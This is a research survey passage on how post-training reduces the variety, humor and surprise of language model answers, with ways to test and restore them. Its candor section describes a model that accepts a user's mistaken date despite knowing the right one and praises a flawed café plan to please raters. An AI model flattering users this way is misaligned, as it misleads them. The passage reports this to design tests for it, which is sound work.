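"Designed to" slightly overstates the argument, which depends on β being small relative to the reward gaps or on unequal starting probabilities. In the paper's simulations, a larger β preserved several good answers but also produced more bad ones. The argument also describes the result of perfect training, and real training can leave answers either more varied or less varied than that.

In a toy experiment, training reduced the variety of a model's answers more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Across several values of β, however, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it had favored from the start. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues,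 2025) describes a feedback loop that may explain the difference. When a model trains on its own latest answers, those answers become less varied, and so does its training data.

In a more realistic test, training narrowed the answers only slightly. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and two standard algorithms, then tested it on creative questions. The average difference in meaning between its answers fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The number of functionally distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, and the variety of wording rose.

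Many recent training recipes for reasoning and agents have no KL penalty, including those Lambert lists for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lanchantin and colleagues note that without the penalty, putting all the probability on one top-scoring answer is optimal even if others score just as well. But any mixture of the top-scoring answers is also optimal, and Lambert cites research in which models trained on their own output tended to settle on the solution closest to where they began. The mathematics explains why answers narrow, but researchers need experiments to measure how much.

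### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four post-trained versions of each. Three came from the successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

The researchers first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly close to evenly spread. The post-trained models strongly favored 7, and most were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models by a standard statistical measure. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the least affected. Seven was already the base models' most common answer, so post-training exaggerated an existing lean. In sequences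 of ten numbers, the post-trained models typically avoided repeating any number, as people do when they try to look random. Truly random sequences and those from the base models most often contained three repeats.

West and Potts then had the models play two games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. The opponent saw the probabilities of the model's next move and played the best reply to the most likely one. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and about 71 in hide-and-seek with seven hiding places.

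| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, complete | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every comparison, but the drop in performance was split differently across training stages in the two games. In hide-and-seek, SFT accounts for more than half of the drop from the base model to the complete Tülu model. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT accounts for a fifth to a third of the drop, and DPO for most of the rest.

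The poetry test is closer to ordinary chatbot use than rock-paper-scissors, though much smaller. People compared pairs of four-line poems by the 70B base model, the complete Tülu model and Llama-Instruct, with separate sets of comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Each model wrote five poems on each of four topics. On all four, the base model wrote the poem rated most original, including one about coffee that opens "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", but never the one rated most pleasant. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

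The base model's typical poem was unpopular, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Post-training therefore removed some originality that readers could recognize but mostly did not enjoy, which falls short of surprise, meaning an answer that is both unexpected and good. The correlation also seems to conflict with Findeis and colleagues' finding that raters tended to choose the more creative answer. Their creativity labels came from a model judge, while West and Potts asked people about originality directly.

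### The stage at which variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the variety of answers from Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, across its published training stages. For each prompt in 15 tasks they generated 16 answers and measured the average difference in meaning between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

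| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. In Think, nearly all of the loss of variety had occurred by the end of SFT. In Instruct, DPO caused about a third of it. RL-Zero, trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, kept nearly all of its variety.

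Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct largely to the SFT data, which came from only two teacher models for Think and a wider set for Instruct. The comparison is confounded because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after Think's SFT. Instruct's −38 is therefore a partial recovery from Think's −62. Think's small loss of variety during DPO is also hard to interpret, since SFT had left little variety to remove.

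Stories lost much of their variety. The base model's 16 samples amounted to an estimated 6.9 truly different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. The finished models' vocabulary became more varied, so a user looking only at the wording could miss the repetition. A model judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept its variety but won only about half of its comparisons, because nothing in its training rewarded good stories.

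Losing variety does no harm when the missing answers were wrong. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. It was 83% for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for one of two programming tests. Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't show whether the ones that training removed were dull or good.

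### How much is due to preference training

Earlier studies also disagree about which training stage reduces variety. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety relative to SFT. Skobelev and colleagues add that Kirk's study found this drop in summaries but no meaningful difference in instruction following. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Peeperkorn and colleagues on storytelling in which DPO caused the steepest drop. But in the two model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested, stories became more predictable at SFT, and DPO did not make them any more so.

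Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't have to narrow the range of a model's answers. Its loss is high whenever the model gives a low probability to one of the example answers, so, as Lambert explains, it pushes the model to cover everything in the data. When only two teachers wrote the examples, the data has little variety to cover. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, in three of the four models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate.

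Preference training can also narrow answers when no rater has expressed a taste. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a random person 10,000 times, and it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They then trained it further with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was in the right format and the rejected one was not. This training did not reward any name over another, yet the version trained on its own latest output gave less varied answers than before.

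On this evidence, preference training is one of several causes, and in Olmo 3 it had a smaller effect than SFT. Its share is hard to isolate because it nearly always comes after SFT. Running DPO on a base model with the same preference pairs would show how much variety it removes when none has already been lost to SFT. GPT models judged some of the pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, so that model's drop in variety is not purely a result of human taste.

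The optimum applies to each prompt separately, so the consequences differ by trait. A model that has collapsed on one prompt can still joke in a playful chat and stay serious after a bereavement, if raters prefer that in each case. However, everyone who makes the same request hears much the same joke, which harms surprise more than it harms timing. Candor doesn't need variety, since the café owner should hear about the 150 passers-by every time. But if the starting model is equally likely to warn the owner or praise the plan, and 55% of raters prefer the praise, the optimal model at β = 0.05 praises the plan about 98% of the time.

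## How can one test whether a trait is deliberate?

A tester can check whether a model jokes only at the right moments by counting its jokes where people want them and where they don't. Judging whether the jokes are any good is harder, because people often disagree and the models that developers use as judges in their place have weaknesses too.

### Counting wanted and unwanted jokes

Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts that invite a joke and 100 that do not, and gives them all to two models.

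| | Jokes when invited | Jokes when not invited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50 points |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 58 points |

The difference between the two rates measures control. A model that always jokes, never jokes or jokes at random scores 0. Model B tells fewer jokes than model A but has more control over when it tells them.

The difference gives unwanted jokes and missed opportunities equal weight, and it doesn't account for how often each kind of prompt comes up. If only one request in ten invites a joke, then over 1,000 requests model A will make 80 wanted and 270 unwanted jokes, while model B will make 60 wanted and 18 unwanted ones. More than three quarters of A's jokes would then be unwanted, compared with less than a quarter of B's.

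With 100 prompts of each kind, the 8-point gap between the models has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. A tester would need nearly 800 prompts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap that small. But the gap in unwanted jokes, 30 against 2, is far too large to be chance.

The prompts that invite a trait should otherwise closely resemble the prompts that don't. If all the inviting prompts are about parties and all the others are about tax, a model could pass the test by joking whenever the word "party" appears. A better pair of prompts would ask for farewell cards for two colleagues, one leaving to travel and the other leaving because of illness. People should also label the prompts before any model answers them, because a tester who has already read a good joke may decide that the prompt invited it.

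A personality test can't replace the count if it asks a model to describe itself, because a model can describe itself as witty and tactful and still joke about the sick colleague. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a personality test for chatbots developed by Gregory Serapio-García and other researchers, who also showed that a chatbot's "personality" can be manipulated.

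To test whether surprise is deliberate, one can compare a model's answers to open and closed requests, asking it 20 times to invent a name for a character in a story and 20 times to name the capital of Australia. A model that is surprising on purpose gives many good names for the character but only one for the capital.

### Counting objections to true and false claims

The same design distinguishes candor from contrariness. The tester gives the model correct and mistaken claims in the same confident tone, such as that the Second World War ended in 1945 or in 1947. The tester then subtracts the model's rate of objection to the correct claims from its rate of objection to the mistaken ones. A model that objects to 90% of both shows no candor on this measure, even though it objects to most of the mistaken claims.

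Such objections are useless to the user. If half the user's claims are wrong, a claim this model objects to still has a 50% chance of being wrong. A model that objects to 70% of mistaken claims and 5% of correct ones objects less often, but about 93% of the claims it objects to are wrong.

The tester should also ask each question neutrally, without the user's claim, to see which answer the model's own evidence supports. If the neutral answer is 1947, the model's objection to 1945 is an honest mistake. If the neutral answer is 1945 but the model accepts 1947 from the user, it has the right answer and fails to give it.

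Plans and opinions have no answer key, but a tester can give them a known flaw. For example, a plan for a café that needs 200 customers a day could put it on a street where 150 people pass daily in one version and 15,000 in another, with all other details the same. A candid model raises the lack of passers-by only in the first version. To test bluntness separately, the tester can ask for a plain reply about the café in one prompt and a gentle reply in another. The model's tone should change with the request while its verdict stays the same.

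### Ranking jokes in a tournament

The counts show when a model jokes, but not whether the jokes are good. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) used model judges to assess quality and found that scoring each joke on a fixed scale worked badly, because the scores showed anchoring and the ranking collapsed. Simple comparisons between two jokes had other problems, including too many ties, a bias toward long jokes and, in some judges, a bias toward jokes by models from their own family.

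HumorRank is a tournament designed to reduce these problems. Nine models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, each write a joke for the same prompt. A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the jokes two at a time and picks a winner or declares a tie. In the same response, it labels what made the winning joke work and where the losing one failed. Each prompt gives 36 pairs, so 700 prompts from two collections produced 25,200 comparisons.

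The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, converts the results into a rating for each model. Unlike reward model scores, these ratings use the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

On the larger collection, GPT-5 came first with 1,315 and Kimi K2 second with 1,242. The 73-point gap means GPT-5 should win about 60% of their contests. Llama 3.3 70B ranked its own jokes eighth of nine, so it did not obviously favor itself.

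Comparing every pair takes much more work as the number of models grows. Ajayi and Mitra also tried Swiss pairing, a method from chess tournaments that mostly matches models of similar standing. Three rounds used only 12 of the 36 possible comparisons per prompt and gave almost the same rankings as comparing every pair. Two rounds used eight, but the rankings were less stable.

A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, repeated the full tournament, and its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.889 with the first judge's on both collections. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they reverse, so the judges agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs of models, but on only 83% of individual contests. Averaging over hundreds of prompts produces a stable ranking even when single verdicts are unreliable, but DPO trains on single verdicts.

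Three people then compared 90 pairs in which both jokes were funny. Ajayi and Mitra measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.416 among the three people, 0.432 with the Llama judge added and 0.407 with the Qwen judge added, so each model agreed with the people about as well as another person might. The two model judges agreed more with each other (0.505), perhaps because they share tastes that people don't. A second model's agreement may therefore be weaker confirmation than it appears.

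The value of 0.416 is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, the labels were the names of the winning models. With nine names, the formula gives a low rate of chance agreement, even though a rater chooses between only two models at a time. Raters who chose by coin toss would match on half the pairs and score about 0.44 if all nine names were equally common. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that the three raters agreed more often than they would by chance. If the labels were instead "first joke" and "second joke", 0.416 would mean that the raters agreed on about 71% of pairs.

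Every prompt in this tournament calls for a joke, so a model could win and still joke about the sick colleague's card. The tournament therefore complements the control test but can't replace it.

### Picking the funnier caption or the better story

*The New Yorker* runs a contest in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and vote on them. This gives researchers far more human judgments than three raters can supply. Vural and colleagues trained models to predict which of two captions readers preferred. They first trained the models on discussions and guides by caption writers, then on worked analyses that identify what is odd in the drawing and test each caption against it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct choices and well-grounded explanations.

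The team used the standard test and two others that Zhou and colleagues made in 2025. One pairs a caption from readers' top ten with one ranked around 1,000th. The other pairs a caption ranked in the 30s with one ranked just above 300th, so both are competent. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Standard test | Top 10 or about 1,000th | 30s or 300s |
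|---|---|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model, trained | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |
| The same model before this training | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 |
| o3, a 2025 OpenAI model | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| Nonexpert people | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Expert caption writer | 100 | 60 | 40 |

On the standard test, the trained model beat a group of 21 nonexperts by more than ten points. This does not make it a better judge of humor than people in general, because it was trained on the contest, the nonexperts had not studied it, and the one expert got every answer right. Training did help more than prompting. A 7-billion-parameter version rose from 55.1% to 64.4% with the full training, but only to 55.3% when the researchers just asked it to reason step by step.

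On the hardest test, the trained model did no better than guessing, and nobody else did much better. The expert picked the readers' choice only 40% of the time. Vural and colleagues attribute this to experts valuing originality and craft, while voters favor widely accessible captions. Or the order of two captions in the middle of a readers' poll may be mostly noise. Either way, a judge like this can help remove weak jokes but is little help in choosing between two decent ones.

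Similar trouble appears in other kinds of writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese text pairs in eight genres, including humor. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

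Standard reward models, which output a single score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average. General-purpose language models used as judges did so 53.9% of the time. In the humor genre, standard reward models averaged about 53% across eight results (four models in two languages). Two of those models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but correcting it would probably not change these results much.

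The annotators' labels may explain part of the failure. If no annotator gives a tie, at least two of the three must agree on which text is better, so the agreement rule is weaker than it sounds. The labels can't be mere noise, because RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B predicted the English ones 81.8% of the time. It is a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing. The abstract gives 81.8% as the result for generative reward models in general, but the six results for this type average about 65%. The best model scored 73% on English humor, its second-lowest genre.

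Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better. The results still help explain how an ordinary RLHF pipeline can miss humor. A reward model that picks the funnier text 53% of the time gives the model in training almost no information about what is funny, even if the raters had excellent taste. The generative models and the caption judge both did better when they reasoned in writing, though the caption results suggest that prompting a model to reason isn't enough without training.

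### How much of a verdict can a rubric capture?

Developers often give a model judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as a clear setup or a concise punchline. A rubric works only if people can put into words what they like. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how far people can do this, using 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their humor data includes votes on Reddit jokes, contest awards, and sketches that Saturday Night Live aired or cut.

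They compared three ways of predicting the verdicts:

- Programs that check something countable, such as the length of a text.
- Programs together with criteria written in words, which a language model applies.
- A language model trained directly on the texts and the verdicts, with the criteria scores as extra input.

If the third method predicts better than the second, people share some preference that the criteria don't capture. Such a gap could also mean that nobody has thought of the right criteria yet, so the researchers searched for criteria in repeated rounds and estimated how much further searching could add. Apart from an allowance for rare but valuable discoveries, their estimate is:

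remaining value ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is the improvement from the last round and μ is the estimated chance that the next proposed criterion is new. If the last round improved prediction by 1 point and 20% of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most about 0.25 points, so the search can run out of new criteria before the gap closes.

Stated criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Humor was unusual in that criteria written in words did well but countable checks did less well. People can largely explain why a joke works, but a program can't easily confirm it. These percentages exclude personal taste, which matters a great deal in comedy and can't be captured by any shared rubric.

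The part of people's preferences that stated criteria miss may matter more for surprise than its size suggests, because human annotators found that the gaps tended to occur where work was novel, clearly written and surprising. Spangher and colleagues also found that giving more weight to stated criteria made a preference model lose more of the unstated preference, but the reverse did not happen. A developer who uses a rubric to train a model to tell jokes could therefore get jokes that have a proper setup, a clear reversal and a short punchline but lack part of what audiences enjoy. The gap also tended to be wider when more people took part in the judgment, so it may be largest for a chat assistant's mass audience.

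HumorRank's labels are also a kind of rubric. When jokes written by Llama 3.3 70B lost, the judge labeled 51% of them as clichés and 41% as having a weak punchline. The labels give a developer more information than a rating does, but no human experts have checked whether they are right.

### Does training change a judge's taste?

Replacing raters with model judges brings another risk, because post-training makes a model's writing more predictable and might also teach the model to favor predictable writing when it judges. Such a judge would give a model no credit for learning to surprise, and might even score it lower. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for this effect by following the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families through training, both as writers and as judges.

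Seven versions of the models, from base to finished, each wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other model family, so a preference for its own family's stories could not affect the result. Since base models can't reliably follow instructions, the researchers showed each judge two stories followed by an unfinished sentence, "The more creative response is Response", and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories and repeated the test with "better" in place of "creative".

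For each judge, they fitted this equation:

p = a + b · (difference in surprise) + c · (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability of choosing the first story, and surprise is the first story's average surprisal per token minus the second's, each computed under the base model of that story's own family. Surprise is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms. A negative b means the judge favors the more predictable story when length is held fixed.

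The measured change in the models' stories depended on which model scored them. When a base model from the other family scored the stories, surprise fell after SFT but did not fall further after DPO. But the stories became more predictable to each family's own finished model, relative to its base model, after both SFT and DPO. For OLMo-2, the finished model's surprise minus the base model's was +0.43 nats per token on the base model's stories, −0.12 after SFT and −0.57 after DPO. The order was the same for all ten prompts in both families. DPO had moved the writing further toward the family's own style, even though the writing was no easier for the other family's base model to predict.

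The models' judgments of which story was better hardly changed between the base and finished versions. OLMo-2's slope b went from −0.057 to −0.069, which raises the more predictable story's advantage on an average pair from about 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Zephyr's slope moved the other way, from +0.024 to +0.076. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a larger shift toward predictable stories, up to about 5 points on pairs with a very wide gap in surprise.

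Training made one of the questions work less well. Before measuring taste, the researchers checked how often each judge preferred a real story to the same words in random order. The table shows the results.

| Judge | Asked which is more creative | Asked which is better |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, SFT | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, finished | 48% | 98% |
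| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, DPO (finished) | 40% | 98% |

Most of the trained judges failed on "creative" because they usually answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT version instead chose the scrambled text with high confidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Using each model's chat format changed little, but replacing "creative" with "better" fixed the problem. The code had produced "more better", but the two SFT judges also passed when the researchers corrected the grammar.

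The same judges gave varied answers on ordinary pairs of stories, so the word "creative" isn't necessarily useless there. But a tester who wants to reward surprise would naturally ask which text is more creative, and that wording is the less safe one with these judges. Including some scrambled stories in the test would reveal the problem with little extra work.

Even with "better", the judges chose a story written for the right prompt over one written for another prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. This matters for testing deliberate traits because a judge that can barely detect whether a story fits the request is unlikely to detect whether a joke does. These judges are 7-billion-parameter models, and larger ones may do better. A tester can check a judge for this weakness by including some answers written for the wrong prompt.

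One uncertainty remains about the judges' taste. Each pair set a story from one training stage against a story from another, so a preference for predictable writing and a preference for later-stage writing look much the same. Separating them requires stories by a single model that differ in predictability but not in quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce them with the finished Zephyr model in three ways:

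- They asked for a response that the model would give less than 10% of the time. The stories were no less predictable, and the model reached for melodrama such as apocalypses and last calls.
- They raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3. This made the stories much less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a river on a map "hasn't existed for centuries" and, a paragraph later, someone must have erased it.
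- They picked out ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable. The difference was smaller, and two of the four they checked had serious breaks in logic.

The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Four of the pairs were extreme by design, so these counts are only suggestive. A judge that favors the predictable story in pairs like these may be favoring the one that makes sense. A fair test of whether it prefers predictability needs surprising stories that are also coherent, which this model could not reliably write.

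## Can a model be trained to surprise?

Finished assistants give a narrower range of answers than the base models they came from. Post-training may only have made the other answers rare, in which case a better prompt may bring them back. Or it may have destroyed the ability to produce them, and developers would then have to restore it with more training or train differently from the start.

### Erased or hidden

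*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss. In default collapse, a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. In steerability loss, the model stops adopting other perspectives even when asked. A model that tells the same pun to everyone who asks for a coffee joke shows default collapse. If it still tells that pun when a user asks for a different kind of coffee joke, it has also lost steerability.

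Their experiments used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that expressed opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one end, using SFT on all three, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, even on topics left out of training. In the DPO and RLHF runs, the models were worse at following these instructions when the KL penalty was weaker. Some models that failed the multiple-choice version could still argue for the other side in their own words, but longer training weakened that ability too.

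A model might fail such a request because it can't tell which answer fits, or because it recognizes the right answer but refuses to give it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the models which of the two answers expressed a given value. Where steering failed, the models usually got this wrong too, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. The researchers then gave the final Llama models a little SFT on these recognition questions. Recognition and steering both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the trained default remained largely unchanged.

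Such a quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there but had become hard to access. The evidence is indirect, because the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts and because picking out the collectivist answer is much easier than writing a fresh joke.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method by Zhang and colleagues, tests more directly whether variety survives, because it involves no training at all. It works as follows:

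1. The prompt asks for several answers to one request, usually five, with a probability for each.
2. It tells the model to sample the answers at random from its full range, or only from answers with a probability below 10%.
3. The user or a program picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any prompt. When asked for one joke about coffee, it gives the stock joke. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives a typical set of five, which has to contain more than one joke. Zhang and colleagues also prove that such a set can reproduce the base model's distribution. But the proof assumes that the model writes down the right probabilities, so it shows only that this is possible.

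In one check, direct requests to name a US state produced California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed states with probabilities, those probabilities, averaged over ten trials, roughly matched how often each state appears in a large training corpus.

The main tests covered jokes, stories and poems, and the models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. An automatic score, with a maximum of 100, measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

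| | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

From the opening words "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes from the home of a man who loves her. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about a friend's curt farewell email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

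For jokes, about nine-tenths of the gain came from asking for a list, and adding verbalized probabilities helped little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found no clear advantage for verbalized probabilities over a plain list. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers with a plain list of up to 50 and 84% with verbalized probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods were about a point apart.

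Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of the poems across the training stages of Tülu 3 70B. The base model scored 45.4. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, or 24% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it was still about 30 after DPO, or 67% of the base model's score. Both post-DPO scores came from the same weights, so the model must retain much of the variety that DPO seems to remove.

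Prompting cannot bring out all of a model's variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores some of the base model's layers in the post-trained model. On open-ended questions, the resulting model gave more varied answers than the ordinary post-trained model, even when both received the Verbalized Sampling prompt, and its precision stayed high.

Verbalized Sampling in its basic form also made writing somewhat worse, according to a model judge, though the drop was smaller in larger models. Variants that had the model reason first, or spread the answers over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Small models may gain little, as Nik Khah and Bahreini found when they asked Zephyr for improbable stories.

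Researchers have tried to train models to vary their answers, so that users don't have to request five jokes to get one good one. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to draw answers from the distributions they can state. The training also helped with kinds of distribution it had not covered, and 77% of that improvement remained when the prompt no longer listed the valid outcomes.

### Preferring rare answers that score well

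Diverse Preference Optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO formula but changes which answers go into the pairs. Developers who build pairs with a reward model commonly set the highest-scoring answer against the lowest-scoring one. The new method chooses them differently:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. Answers near the top of the score range form a high group, and answers near the bottom form a low group. A setting called ρ fixes how far each group extends.
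4. The rarest answer in the high group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the low group becomes the rejected one.

If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the high group contains every answer scoring 7 or more, so a fresh pun scoring 7.5 can become the preferred answer over a stock pun scoring 9. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by a model judge.

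Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in this way on two tasks. The first was inventing random people. An average of 24% of the original model's first names, birthplaces and occupations were unique. That fell to 8.5% after DPO on the model's own latest answers and rose to 54% after the equivalent training with the new method, with almost no change in quality scores. The 45.6% gain reported in the abstract is the difference between those two results in percentage points. The share of unique entries was more than six times as high with the new method as with DPO.

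The second task was to list five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the lists were 74.6% more varied than those of the DPO model, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of the lists. The new method produced 58 different words at the same average score. They included "perspicacious" and "ennui", which are unusual but not obviously better.

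The gain was smaller in complete stories. When the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list, the lists from the new method led to only 15% more distinct words than the DPO lists, and quality was 2% lower. Setting ρ to 50% doubled the gain to 30%, with a 7% lower quality score.

These quality scores all come from a reward model. In *Beyond Correctness*, standard reward models chose the better piece of creative writing barely more than half the time. The method can find rare answers that score well, but it depends on the reward model to distinguish good surprises from odd ones.

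### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues change the training objective. The KL penalty, which in their account drives much of the collapse, is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The entropy H(π) measures how widely the model spreads its answers. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) measures how improbable those answers are under the starting model. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy a weight of its own, α, which has nothing to do with the α for typicality bias:

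maximize E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The best model under this objective is π ∝ π_standard^(β/α), where π_standard is the optimum of ordinary training with the same β. When α equals β, the result is the same as ordinary training. A larger α flattens the distribution, as a temperature of α/β would if it applied to complete answers. If two answers start equally likely and 55% of raters prefer one, ordinary training at β = 0.1 produces that answer 88% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 reduces this to 73%, and raising it to 1 reduces it to 55%, the same as the share of raters who prefer that answer.

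With ordinary temperature sampling, a model can produce one bad word and then have to continue from it. A method that works on complete answers avoids this problem. At a temperature of 1.4, a DPO-trained Mistral model began a story about a doctor and drifted into fragments of computer code. A version trained with α/β = 2 wrote coherent stories about doctors named Alanna and Emma Hughes.

Slocum and colleagues trained both versions on HH-RLHF and compared them on nine pairs of measures, each pairing one measure of quality with one of variety. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs, and beat every sampling rule they tried on six. Quality still fell at high values of α, but the output never became mostly nonsense.

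The formula raises every probability to the same power, which never changes the order of the answers. If a stock joke is the most likely answer, it stays the most likely at every α. A fresh pun becomes more common, but so do worse jokes that were even rarer. Diverse Preference Optimization can move a rare answer ahead of a common one because it trains on pairs in which the rare answer is preferred.

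### Rewarding word association

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models on Codenames, a game whose result can be checked without human ratings. One player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to several target words on a board and away from the others. For example, "platform" might link "chair", "altar" and "stage".

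The model practiced both roles. When it gave the clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the guesses, and the reward was:

reward = (targets guessed ÷ all targets) − (non-targets guessed ÷ all non-targets) − (guesses not on the board ÷ all guesses)

With four targets and four non-targets, a clue that leads Gemini to three targets and one non-target earns 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

A good clue has to fit several words at once, much as a good punchline has to fit its set-up. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the clue is unexpected. The boards came from lists of words about a topic, such as "tide", "wave" and "salt" for the ocean, and the obvious clue "ocean" could earn the full reward.

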